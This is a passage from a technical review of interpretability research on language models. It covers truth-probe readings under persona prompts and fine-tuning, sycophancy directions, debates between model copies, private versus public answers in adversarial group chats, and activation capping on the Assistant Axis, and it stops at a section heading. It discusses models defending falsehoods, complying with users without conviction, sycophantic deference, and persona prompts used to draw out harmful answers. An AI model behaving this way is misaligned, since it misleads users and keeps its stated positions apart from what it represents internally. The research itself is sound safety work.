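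The figures for emergent misalignment also cover different claims. The +0.28 rise in truth readings applies to "historical evil", meaning statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. The 56% defence rate covers 390 false statements in 13 categories, including ordinary factual errors. Truth readings for ordinary errors hardly moved (+0.01), yet the model defended many of them too. A general reluctance to retract therefore explains part of the defence rate, but not all of it, because the model defended true statements only 35% of the time.

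When playing a persona, fine-tuned Llama defended a claim 0.5% of the time if it was a falsehood the persona rejected, 14.2% if it was a falsehood the persona believed, and 64.9% if it was a truth the persona accepted. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether pervades all space. When challenged, he replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The system prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down was also in character. But modesty alone would not explain why the models defended truths so much more often than falsehoods.

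The fine-tuned personas defended believed falsehoods more often when those falsehoods had higher truth-probe scores. The defence rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

Personas defended believed falsehoods more with each step from the lightest method to the heaviest, so the prompted personas defended them less than the fine-tuned ones did.

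### The trace that a prompted role leaves

Believed falsehoods nonetheless scored higher than rejected ones under system prompts. The gap was +0.86 at layer 56 and was positive for all 15 personas. But the role lowered the scores of both kinds of falsehood. At layer 30, where the researchers report the changes separately, rejected falsehoods fell by 1.88, believed ones by only 0.91, and simple truths by 2.38. The role mainly kept Darwin's mistakes from falling as far as the other statements, rather than raising them towards the truth.

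The +0.86 gap is also smaller than it looks, because it is in the probe's raw units, not on the calibrated scale from 0 to 1. For character training, Sturgeon and colleagues report a gap of +0.56 in raw units and +0.04 on the calibrated scale. If both raw figures come from the base model's probe, as seems likely, the calibrated gap under system prompts is only about 0.06. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, they found a calibrated gap of 0.033, and the gap was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

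Some of this trace may come from priming. The team ran controls for the method that put biographical facts in the context.

| Facts placed in the context | Gap in Llama 3.3 70B | Gap in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own biography | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts from other personas' biographies | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Encyclopaedia-style facts (two versions) | +0.33, +0.36 | −2.24, −0.16 |

The paper concludes that the controls do not reproduce the effect. That holds for Qwen, but in Llama other people's biographies produced three-quarters of the gap, and facts about places such as Antarctica produced more than a third. Most of those other people also lived in the past, so their biographies could favour some of the same outdated beliefs. Llama's gap was +0.88 with either 10 or 32 biographical facts, even though the share of in-character answers doubled from 25.1% to 50.4%. If the gap measured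 how far Llama had adopted the person's beliefs, it should have grown too. These readings come from the less reliable layer 30, and the researchers did not run matching controls for system prompts.

The paper makes a reasonable argument that the probe is not simply detecting what the persona would say. A separate probe distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). But a role could shift activations along both directions at once, so these results do not show that the gap reflects truth.

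A model that had fully adopted Darwin's worldview should also score continental drift lower. Prompting did not lower the scores of truths the personas would reject any more than the scores of truths they would accept, although the two sets were not matched by topic. Character training did lower scores more for truths the personas would reject, and the character-trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

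### Falsehoods the model wrote itself

Placing the statements in the user's turn doesn't show whether the model would make them itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and uses falsehoods that models wrote in character. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. The models answered factual questions in one short sentence, once in character and once as the default assistant. The researchers kept only the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character.

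Most existing probes separated true answers from false ones in Llama fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them just by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table shows the AUROCs for four of their probes in this condition.

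| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements, read at the last token | 0.607 | 0.823 |
| Trained on statements in chat format, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.885 | 0.668 |
| The same, with forced-opposite questions added to the training | 0.976 | 0.900 |
| Read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 |

The probe in the top row resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, and in Llama it did little better than chance. Moving it from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898. Small changes in a last-token reading could therefore mean the probe was insensitive rather than that the role had no effect. This is less likely because Sturgeon and colleagues used a much later layer (56 instead of 18), where their probe separated true from false statements in chat format with an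 AUROC of 0.92, and because its readings shifted clearly under emergent misalignment.

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether probes measure obedience to the prompt instead of truth. In one test, the system prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply was either a correct sum in round brackets or an incorrect one in square brackets. In Llama, the plain-statement probe had an AUROC of 0.070, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the correct answer that didn't. A persona prompt creates the same conflict, because a true answer disobeys it. Probing a statement in the user's turn avoids this conflict, because the statement is not the model's answer and can't obey or disobey the prompt.

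The forced-opposite questions address this problem by instructing the model to give the wrong answer while the training labels still follow the facts. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day for a similar purpose. The third probe, whose training included these questions, scored true answers higher than false ones in most cases, even in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings had reversed in conversation. In Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.999 for an astrologer and 0.843 for a life coach who believes that intentions shape reality, the personas closest in subject to the chakras conversation. Its lowest AUROC was 0.693, for the Harry Potter wizard. The researchers suggest that facts about richly described fictional worlds may be deeply entangled with facts about the real one.

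### Why a conversation reversed readings that a role did not

The experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues and by Lampinen and colleagues differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Context | A description of a person, or biographical facts | Several turns about the disputed subject |
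| Text measured | A statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| Token | Last token of the statement | The answer itself |
| Comparison | Believed and rejected falsehoods | Right and wrong answers to one question |

The choice of model probably isn't the main reason for the different results, since von Klinski and colleagues could still read the facts in Gemma 3 27B while it played a role. The answers they tested were also in the model's own turn, so the position of the text is a less likely explanation. But those answers were full sentences, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took their readings at a bare "Yes" or "No", where the activation may depend heavily on whether the answer fits the preceding conversation.

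The comparisons also measure different things. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, Sturgeon and colleagues did not compare the score of a claim, such as Darwin's about the aether, with the score of its denial. A claim could score below the middle of the calibrated scale and still score higher than its denial, so their results can't rule out this kind of reversal. Von Klinski and colleagues did compare opposite answers to the same question, and with their best probe the true answer usually scored higher.

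The most likely explanation seems to be what the context contains. In the chakras conversation, the assistant itself had made the disputed claims. A prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether, and von Klinski and colleagues did not allow their persona prompts to specify beliefs about the facts they tested. The results in *Believe It or Not* fit this explanation, since standard truth probes usually classified false facts as true when researchers implanted them by prompting. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, likewise found that truth probes respond to preceding sentences, often including ones that should be irrelevant to whether a claim is true.

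If this is right, a model's truth readings depend more on the assertions in its context than on the role it is playing. Role-play alone would then not fully explain Gemma's reversals. Lampinen and colleagues saw swings when Gemma argued both sides, but these do not show whether the role or the assertions caused them, because each change of side also added new assertions.

The result also depends on the probe. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues told a model that it was playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and that its reply could agree or disagree with her. In Gemma 3 27B, the chat-format probe ranked the false answer above the true one every time (AUROC 0.000). When the probe's training data included forced-opposite questions, it almost never did (0.999). *Believe It or Not* reports a similar result for adversarial probes, which were trained specifically to tell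 implanted falsehoods from truths and identified most of the falsehoods that the standard probes had missed. The reading along one direction can therefore be reversed while correct information is present elsewhere in the activations.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests why a conversation might affect a general truth direction. In experiments with models trained on artificial data, probes separated true from false answers better when the truthful speakers in the data formed a recognisable group. A truth direction in a larger model might also represent what reliable speakers tend to say. Playing a Victorian naturalist would not necessarily change who counts as reliable, but a conversation in which the assistant endorses chakras in its own voice might. Nobody has tested this explanation on the conversations that reversed Gemma's readings.

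### What applies to a conversation

The results for system prompts and biographical facts apply most directly to conversations, because in both cases only the context changes. They show that a model can assert a falsehood in character while its truth readings hardly change, so the assertion alone is poor evidence that the model now represents the claim as true. The results of von Klinski and colleagues support this for answers that models wrote themselves, but they elicited each answer with a single question and left gradual drift over a long conversation to future work.

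Neither study supports the claim that context cannot change what a model represents as true, or shows that a prompted role lacks a stance. A role could cause a model to keep giving consistent advice on many subjects while the facts stay readable in the activations and nothing changes along a truth direction. The statements were about facts, so the readings provide little evidence about whether a role changes values.

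The results for persona fine-tuning, character training and emergent misalignment come from models whose weights were changed, so the 62.3% defence rate and the lift of +0.28 are not evidence of what an argument, flattery or a prompt could do. Training can also change the direction used for the measurement. After character training, the truth direction at layer 56 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original. The gap between believed and rejected falsehoods after character training was +0.04, +0.20 or +0.39, depending on the probe and the calibration.

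## When internal readings and stated positions disagree

Prompting a model to play a role can change its stated position while hardly changing its internal truth readings. Such a mismatch could mean that the model's output differs from what it represents internally, but there are usually other explanations. The stated position and the internal reading can each change or stay the same during a conversation, which gives four cases.

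| Output | Internal reading | If the reading is sound | Rival explanations | If the direction is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model has taken a new stance | Both respond to the same recent words, or the model is playing a role | It picks up the wording of the new answer |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model complies while still representing its old position | Something other than this trait tipped the answer | It does not cover the disputed position, or has lost sensitivity |
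| Unchanged | Changed | A new position is forming that the model has not yet expressed | The model represents the user's view without adopting it | It picks up topic or style, or its meaning has changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has kept its stance | The stance has moved in a way that neither measure covers | It would not respond to any change |

When the internal reading and the stated position both change, they may not be independent evidence. *Sycophantic Anchors*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, tests for this by comparing a sycophancy probe with a classifier that uses only the text. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe beat the text classifier by 15.2 percentage points, so the activations contained something the classifier had missed. In a Falcon model, the sycophancy may have been mainly in the vocabulary. A better text classifier might narrow the gap for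 Llama too.

The contrast used to build a direction can also make it measure something other than the intended trait. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) builds a sycophancy direction from prompts that already contain an answer, and warns that the contrast may mix sycophancy with which answer the prompt contains. For example, if the agreeing answer were "A" in most of the items, the projection would rise whenever the model was about to say "A", whatever the user believed.

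An answer can change while the reading stays the same because the output depends on more than one direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, describe the probability of a behaviour such as sycophancy as roughly

$$P \approx \sigma\left(\beta^\top (z + \tau)\right)$$

where *z* is the position of the model's state along a few directions related to the behaviour, β is the weight that the output gives to each direction, τ is an offset, and σ converts any number into a probability. They study training, which can move the directions themselves, shift the states along them, or change β and τ. A conversation can't change the weights, but other information in the context could act like a change in τ.

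Suppose there is one direction, β is 1 and the reading *z* is 0.5. With an offset of 0.2, the probability is σ(0.7), or about 67%. If pressure from the user lowers the offset to −1.2, the probability drops to 33% although the reading is still 0.5. Conversely, with an offset of zero, a fall in *z* from 4 to 2 lowers the probability only from 98% to 88%, so the model will usually give the same answer despite a large change in the reading.

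A changed answer can also be a proper response to new evidence. *BeliefScope* (2026) keeps the proposition fixed and varies evidence and pressure separately, because the answer alone doesn't show which of them caused the change.

### Two copies of a model in a debate

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of stated and internal positions over a conversation. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and a choice between two options, such as charging nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. The copies then discussed the choice for ten rounds, with instructions to update their position if the other's reasoning changed their view, and to say so explicitly.

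Each reply ended with the letter A or B. The researchers removed these letters before placing the replies in the context for later rounds, so the copies could influence each other only through their arguments. The scenarios came from five datasets:

- behavioural traits such as impulsivity and empathy;
- managerial decisions that set a goal against avoiding harm;
- opportunities to gain wealth;
- cooperation with another copy of the same model;
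- international survey questions.

The researchers used up to 300 scenarios per dataset with each of three open-weight models, and analysed the conversations that began in disagreement.

The agreement direction comes from a linear classifier trained on activations from the token where the model commits to A or B, at a layer 85% of the way through the network. The label recorded whether the model's decision matched its partner's previous one. Either letter can count as agreement, so a direction that tracked only the letter would not have predicted the label.

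The resulting direction encodes whether a copy agrees with its partner rather than which position it holds. If one copy defends option A throughout and its partner switches to A, the first copy's label changes from disagreement to agreement even though its own position has not changed.

The table summarises the results for each model. The second column gives the range over the five datasets, and the fourth gives the average of a measure of fit explained below.

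| Model | Turns on which the reading reversed course | Decision changes per copy | Average fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 63–71% | 2.48 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 58–62% | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 54–61% | 0.26 | 0.69 |

A reversal is a turn where the reading stops rising and starts to fall, or the opposite. Within single conversations, reversals occurred on 54% to 71% of turns, much more often than the models changed their decisions. The mismatch was largest for Gemma, because most copies kept the same decision to the end while their readings went up and down.

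These reversals are poor evidence that Gemma's position kept changing internally. The count includes reversals of any size, so a reading that stayed at a high level of agreement with slight fluctuations would still reverse often. A series of independent random numbers reverses at about 67% of its interior points, because the middle of any three consecutive numbers is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. A random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down, reverses at 50%. If Simhi and colleagues counted only turns with a neighbour on each side, Ministral's readings reversed about as often as independent random numbers, and the other two models' rates fell between that and a random walk's.

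Their figures also imply that the average trend over the turns explained only about 2% to 19% of the variance in the readings. Most of the rest came from differences between conversations at the same turn, some of which may be real. Replacing the classifier with logistic regression, another kind of linear probe, gave similar results.

The stated decisions may be unreliable as well. In the published conversation about world hunger, a copy of Ministral whose persona did not value wealth wrote that the $200 rate was far more likely to end hunger, but ended by choosing the letter for working unpaid. At the next turn the two copies swapped letters. The labels therefore record two disagreements and two changes of position, although both copies had argued for the $200 rate from the start. An internal reading that showed agreement would have been more accurate here. This is only one conversation,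 but Ministral changed its decisions so often that there are probably others like it.

### What appears in the average

Averaged over many conversations, both measures became much more regular. Simhi and colleagues described stated agreement as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of agreement at the next turn depends only on whether the copies agree now. If *a* is the probability of moving from agreement to disagreement and *b* the probability of the opposite move, conversations that begin in disagreement should reach agreement at turn *t* with probability

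$$p(t) = \frac{b}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^t\right]$$

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, for example, the copies agree in 30% of conversations at turn 1, 48% at turn 2 and 59% at turn 3, and the rate approaches 75%. The real curves differed from this kind of prediction by 7.1 percentage points on average. Assuming a constant rate raised the error to 12.2 points, while also using the turn before last reduced it only slightly, to 6.3.

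The researchers then averaged the internal readings at each turn and related them to *p*(*t*) with a power law:

$$\bar z(t) \approx \alpha\, p(t)^\gamma + \beta$$

They measured the fit on held-out conversations with a rescaled *R*², equal to 1/(2 − *R*²). A perfect fit scores 1, and predicting the average reading at every turn scores 0.5. For Ministral, the mean score over the five datasets was 0.67, equivalent to an ordinary *R*² of about 0.5. When they trained the direction on shuffled agreement labels, the score was 0.42, worse than predicting the average.

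The mean over all three models was 0.59. Four of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset scored below 0.5, including three for Qwen, whose lowest score was 0.11. Simhi and colleagues attribute these four low scores to nearly flat average readings, which left little trend to predict. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that the internal reading barely changed while stated agreement rose. The researchers did not report shuffled-label scores for Qwen and Gemma because differences in variance would have made the comparison misleading, though they say the fits looked weaker.

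The fit is only weak evidence that the curves follow a power law, because a formula with three adjustable constants can match many steadily rising curves when each has only nine points. In two of Ministral's five datasets, the fitted exponent γ reached the researchers' upper limit of 10.

Noise reduction could explain much of the contrast between one conversation and many, despite the argument that averaging also exposes structure. Suppose agreement raises the projection by 0.5, while unrelated features of the text make single readings vary with a standard deviation of 2. The shift would be too small to detect in one conversation. The average of 100 independent conversations would have a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, so the same shift would be 2.5 standard errors and fairly easy to detect. The shuffled-label control shows that the direction has to be related to agreement, but it doesn't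 show that averaging does anything beyond reducing noise.

Like the drift curves on the Assistant Axis, these averages could combine groups of conversations that behaved differently. The researchers looked for such groups and usually found only one, in which agreement rose. In the other cases, mostly Gemma's, they found a rising group and a larger group whose readings stayed near their starting values. No group moved away from agreement, so opposite trends were not cancelling out in the averages.

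### The delay after a change of position

Simhi and colleagues also asked what happened to the reading when one copy changed its decision to match its partner's. They compared readings from the turn before the change to three turns after it with readings from conversations in which the copies had agreed from the start. Their measure of separation is

$$\Delta = 2\,\lvert \text{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

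Δ is 0 when the two groups of readings are indistinguishable and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if a reading from a newly agreeing model exceeded one from the reference group only 30% of the time, Δ would be 0.4. Chance alone would give values of 0.04 to 0.09.

The separation shrank with each turn but was still above chance three turns after the change. On average, then, models stated agreement before their activations looked like those of models that had agreed all along.

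The model may be complying before it is convinced. It would first give the answer that its partner's argument and the instructions encourage, and its internal state would then change as it went on defending that answer. Qwen and Gemma did use more hedging phrases in the three turns after a change, which is a possible sign of uncertainty. But the list of hedging phrases includes "I was wrong", "I concede" and "updating my position". A model that followed the instruction to announce its change of view would use these phrases even if it had no doubts, so the increase is only weak support for this explanation.

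Traces of the earlier disagreement explain the readings at least as well. Suppose a copy changes its decision at turn 4, when all four earlier rounds in its context are disputes. Three turns later, only four of the seven earlier rounds are disputes. A direction that measured the proportion of disputes in the context would approach the reference level gradually, as the readings did. The reference conversations contain no such disputes, so their readings would be high from the beginning.

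The researchers' training method makes this context leakage more likely. To avoid mixing in old preferences, they trained the direction only on turns before the first change of opinion, when two copies can agree only if they have agreed from the start. The classifier therefore learned to separate conversations without a dispute from those with one, and may have learned to detect the dispute as well as the current agreement. A direction trained only on the first turn of discussion gave the same delay, but it has the same weakness, since the copies' opening statements already agree or conflict.

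The meaning of the direction also changed during the conversation. When the researchers trained a separate direction for each turn, neighbouring turns gave the most similar results, and the directions became more stable in later turns. A single direction for all turns may fit some better than others, which could add to the apparent delay or hide part of it.

Asking the model related questions could help separate the two explanations. Suppose it has just accepted the $200 rate. If it still gives its old answers on related matters, such as whether a charity should pay its staff, and changes them only as the reading rises, it becomes more plausible that the model complied before it was convinced. If those answers change at once while the reading lags, the reading probably reflects earlier text.

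### Three ways to agree with a user

If a model sometimes complies without conviction, researchers might hope to identify the kind of compliance from its activations. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) define three modes of sycophancy using facets from HEXACO, a six-dimension model of human personality.

| Mode | Why the character agrees | Typical style |
|---|---|---|
| Passive Affiliative | To preserve warmth and harmony | Gentle, quiet agreement |
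| Strategic Ingratiation | To win approval or social advantage | Enthusiasm and flattery |
| Defensive Conflict-Avoidant | To escape the social risk of disagreeing | Cautious, hedged deference |

The researchers wrote a system prompt for each mode and a neutral prompt describing a balanced person who responds honestly. Google's Gemma 2 9B then responded under each prompt to 948 situations involving social pressure. For each situation, the researchers checked which mode's activations at the last token before the reply were closest to those under the neutral prompt. They compared the written replies in a similar way, using embeddings.

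| Nearest mode to the neutral condition | Activations | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive Conflict-Avoidant | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Strategic Ingratiation | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Passive Affiliative | 8.6% | 25.0% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a conflict-avoidant internal posture by default but expresses it in a socially engaged style. They suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards safe and agreeable answers, may have entrenched this posture. If they are right, reducing flattery in the model's replies would not address the process that produces them.

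The figures describe the model's default under a neutral persona, so they are not evidence that its stance changed in conversation. They are also weak evidence of a mismatch, because one of the three modes has to be nearest to the default even if the model isn't being sycophantic. A judge model gave the neutral replies an average sycophancy score of 0.35, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the three modes. In the activations, the neutral condition formed a cluster completely separate from the conflict-avoidant one, even though that mode was the nearest.

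The distances may mostly reflect how strongly each persona prompt moved the model. If the prompts for conflict avoidance, affiliation and ingratiation shifted the activations from neutral by 3, 4 and 6 units, conflict avoidance would be the nearest mode in every situation because its prompt had the weakest effect. Jain and colleagues do describe this mode's shift as close to the baseline.

The result for the written replies is also fragile. The neutral replies had nearly equal average similarities to Strategic Ingratiation (0.648), Passive Affiliative (0.627) and Defensive Conflict-Avoidant (0.609). A judge model that tried to identify the prompt behind each reply mistook neutral replies most often for Passive Affiliative ones, so the two behavioural measures differ on which mode the output most resembles.

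The gap between activations and output looks larger in another result, but the probes and the judge had different inputs. Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from activations computed with the persona prompt in the context. The judge saw only the replies and, choosing among five kinds of prompt, was right 57.8% of the time. To rule out the prompt as the explanation, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without personas, and a newly trained probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy. However, each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a vulnerable person who wants reassurance or a hostile one who threatens retaliation, so the probe could have recognised the situation instead. Jain and colleagues accept that regularities in the text may explain the separation.

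Their transfer test provides better evidence. At the main layer, a probe trained on the persona prompts was 35.0% accurate on the new scenarios, barely above chance (33.3%). After the researchers standardised the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3%, and to 81.7% at a later layer. The two ways of inducing a mode seem to share some internal structure, but this does not establish a motive for agreeing.

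### Private answers as a second reading

A second reading can come from a model's private answers instead of its activations. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared what models said in a group with what they answered in private. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three copies had instructions to keep asserting the same false answer. The study covered six models and 143 questions from three datasets.

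After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary participant the question in a separate call, with the last five rounds of discussion in context. The answers never entered the chat. A judge model labelled these private answers and the public messages separately. "Private" here means hidden from the other participants. The discussion can still influence the answer, because Huang and colleagues define private belief as the answer that the model gives from its current context.

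Without an adversary, 0.6% of participants ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8% and three to 60.5%. With three adversaries, participants gave the false answer in private on 51.6% of the turns after at least one adversarial message, but endorsed it publicly on only 19.7%. The table shows what they said in the chat on the turns where their private answer was false.

| Public message | Term in the study | Share |
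|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | Full infection | 34.3% |
| Ignores it | Hidden infection | 36.6% |
| Hedges | Hidden infection | 21.2% |
| Rejects it | Inconsistent | 7.4% |

The remaining 0.5% were unrelated to the claim. When the private answer was true, participants publicly endorsed the false claim on only 2.3% of turns, a combination the study calls performative endorsement. This low rate is the opposite of the usual picture of conformity, in which people publicly go along with a group but privately keep their own view.

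Part of the difference arises because the private question demands an answer, while the chat allows a participant to ask about something else. But Huang and colleagues point out that participants who privately gave the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of turns, so the chat format did not prevent them from taking sides. Timing explains little of the difference, since 87.7% of the private answers that were false after a round were already false before it.

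In the original private question, the researchers told participants to rely on their knowledge "and what was discussed", so participants may only have been reporting the discussion. To test this, the researchers asked the question again from the same saved transcripts with different instructions. In one version, they asked for the answer the participant itself believed and said it could disagree with the discussion. In another, they used the same wording but replaced the label "You" on the participant's earlier messages with an anonymous agent number. In a third, they asked what the group had concluded.

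| Question | False answers in the final round | Originally false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% | – |
| Own view | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Own view, own messages anonymised | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| Group's conclusion | 61.5% | 89.6% |

When asked for their own view, participants went back to the true answer in 9.1% of the cases where they had answered falsely, and gave mixed or uncertain answers in another 4.5%. The wording of the question therefore explains a small part of the result on average, but more of it in some models. Gemma 4's share of false answers fell from 69.8% to 54.8%, while Mistral Small's hardly changed.

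The anonymised version tests whether participants were staying consistent with messages they recognised as their own. The result rules out recognition through the label "You", but participants might still have recognised their messages by style or subject. They could also have been copying from the context in general, since it still contained the same words and the adversaries' repeated claims.

In 13.7% of cases, participants said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as their own. They could therefore tell the two questions apart, which is some evidence that their own answers were not just summaries of the chat, but weaker evidence that those answers reflected a stance. The researchers did not test whether the false answer affected answers to related questions or would persist after a change of subject. They also had no activation readings, which might have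 shown whether the true answer was still available when the model gave the false one.

Some false answers may have been reasonable responses to testimony, since many of the questions concerned obscure facts and the participants had no warning that anyone might mislead them. But this does not explain all of the failures. On one dataset, two models knew 85% of the facts beforehand. With three adversaries, Tencent's Hy3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so on 80%.

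The study also complicates the idea that models comply first and are convinced later. In Simhi and colleagues' debates, stated agreement came before the change in the internal reading. In the group discussions, however, the private answer usually changed without any public endorsement. This difference may be partly because the debates required models to state a choice at every turn.

Public concessions sometimes preceded private change. Huang and colleagues looked at participants who spoke first in a round and had given the true answer in private beforehand. Of those who publicly endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those who corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have helped change their answers, or those who endorsed it may already have been closer to changing. Randomly assigning participants to endorse the claim would distinguish these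 explanations.

### One conversation and many

A mismatch between a model's stated position and its internal reading in a single conversation justifies further tests, but not a claim about hidden belief. Suppose a model complies without conviction in 10% of conversations. A mismatch appears in 80% of those, and noise produces a mismatch in 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, 80 would show a mismatch from compliance and 270 would show one from noise, so only about 23% of mismatches would reflect compliance.

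When a model's stated position disagrees with an internal reading, researchers can test whether the mismatch is reliable by repeating the question in several wordings and checking the direction with anchor questions. If the mismatch persists, they can say that the model's answer changed while this reading did not. To say that the model still holds its old position, they would also need evidence that the reading stays the same across a broad range of related questions and that the direction plays a causal role in the model's behavior.

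A mismatch across many conversations supports a claim about the average. The debates are reasonable evidence that the agreement reading tends to change later than the stated decision in these three models. They do not show that any copies were merely complying, let alone which ones. The same limit applies to the private answers. The 86.4% rate describes the false answers as a group, and some of them will have been unstable.

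Averaging reduces noise but keeps any error that all the conversations share. Suppose the model changes its stance completely in every conversation, but the old dispute in the context lowers each reading by 0.5. If single readings have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 400 independent conversations has a standard error of 0.1, so researchers would find a gap of about five standard errors and could mistake it for a reliable sign of compliance. They could check by placing the same dispute, between two other speakers, in conversations where the model had agreed from the start. If the reading were just as low there, the text of the dispute would account for the gap.

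## Testing by intervention whether the direction drives behaviour

A direction's activation can closely track a model's answers without influencing them. Suppose a user's flattery changes two numbers in the activations, but later layers use only one. Both numbers rise whenever the model gives in, so projecting onto either gives the same correlation with its answers. A researcher has to change each number separately to find out which one affects the answers.

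Steering is the simplest way to test whether a direction drives behaviour. Lu and colleagues prompted three models with 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually still describe themselves as AI in these roles, but all three became more likely to give up that identity when steered away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Qwen, prompted as a debugger and steered this way, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to answer harmful questions when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

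These results leave open whether a conversation changes behaviour by moving the model along the axis. Suppose a model abandons a correct answer in 20% of neutral conversations and 70% of conversations where the user applies pressure. If adding a "deference" direction in neutral conversations also raises the rate to 70%, the direction can cause capitulation, but the user's pressure may still work in some other way. A researcher could test this by keeping the pressure and holding the projection onto the direction at its neutral level. If the rate fell from 70% to 30%, 40 of the 50 percentage points added by the pressure would have depended on the shift along the direction. If the rate stayed at 70%, the shift would be a by-product of the pressure.

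Blocking a shift is therefore closer to the needed test than adding one. It also means the researcher doesn't have to choose how large a shift to add. When a direction is added, the answers may not change until the shift is eight times as large as any that a conversation produces.

### Ways to change a projection

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes addition, caps and floors together. The table also includes ablation, which removes a direction from the activation completely. Here *v* is a direction of length 1, *p* is the projection of the activation *h* onto *v*, *s* is the amount added, and τ is a threshold.

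| Operation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | *h* + *sv* | *p* + *s* |
| Cap | *h* − max(0, *p* − τ)*v* | min(*p*, τ) |
| Floor | *h* + max(0, τ − *p*)*v* | max(*p*, τ) |
| Ablation | *h* − *pv* | 0 |

Adding the direction shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whereas a cap or floor on the projection changes only tokens whose projection has crossed the threshold. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which may be far from its usual value. If the projection is 10 in a model's ordinary replies, ablation shifts it by 10, which may be much more than any conversation would.

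### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' activation capping updates an activation as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the threshold is 7 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −3, so the update adds 3*v* and raises the projection to 7. If the projection is 9, the minimum is 0 and the update changes nothing. Lu and colleagues call this a cap, but it is a floor in the table's terms, because drift lowers the projection on the Assistant Axis and the update stops it from falling below the threshold.

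They set the threshold using the projections of the 912,000 responses they had collected to build the axis, and the 25th percentile worked best. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They tested the models on 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, and on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% while largely preserving benchmark performance.

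This is good evidence that persona prompts work partly by moving the model along the axis, or along something close to it. But capping left much of their effect in place. Without capping, the prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. A 60% reduction would still leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The remaining effect may come from other mechanisms, or the cap may have been too loose. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests, so the reduction may be slightly smaller on new prompts.

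The threshold also complicates the interpretation. It is close to the default assistant's average projection, so a good share of ordinary assistant replies must fall below it. Capping raises their projections too, so the intervention both blocks drift and steers the model somewhat towards the assistant.

Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. In the conversation about machine consciousness, the capped Qwen hedged appropriately and encouraged healthier behaviour instead of reinforcing the user's delusions. When told to act as an insider-trading broker, it still took the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused.

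These replays come close to the test described above, but the cap was active from the first turn, so Qwen never made the early concessions and its later replies followed a different transcript. Its better behaviour near the end may come from that transcript rather than from the cap on the final reply. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the original transcript, concessions included, and applying the cap only while the model writes its last reply.

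### Removing a direction

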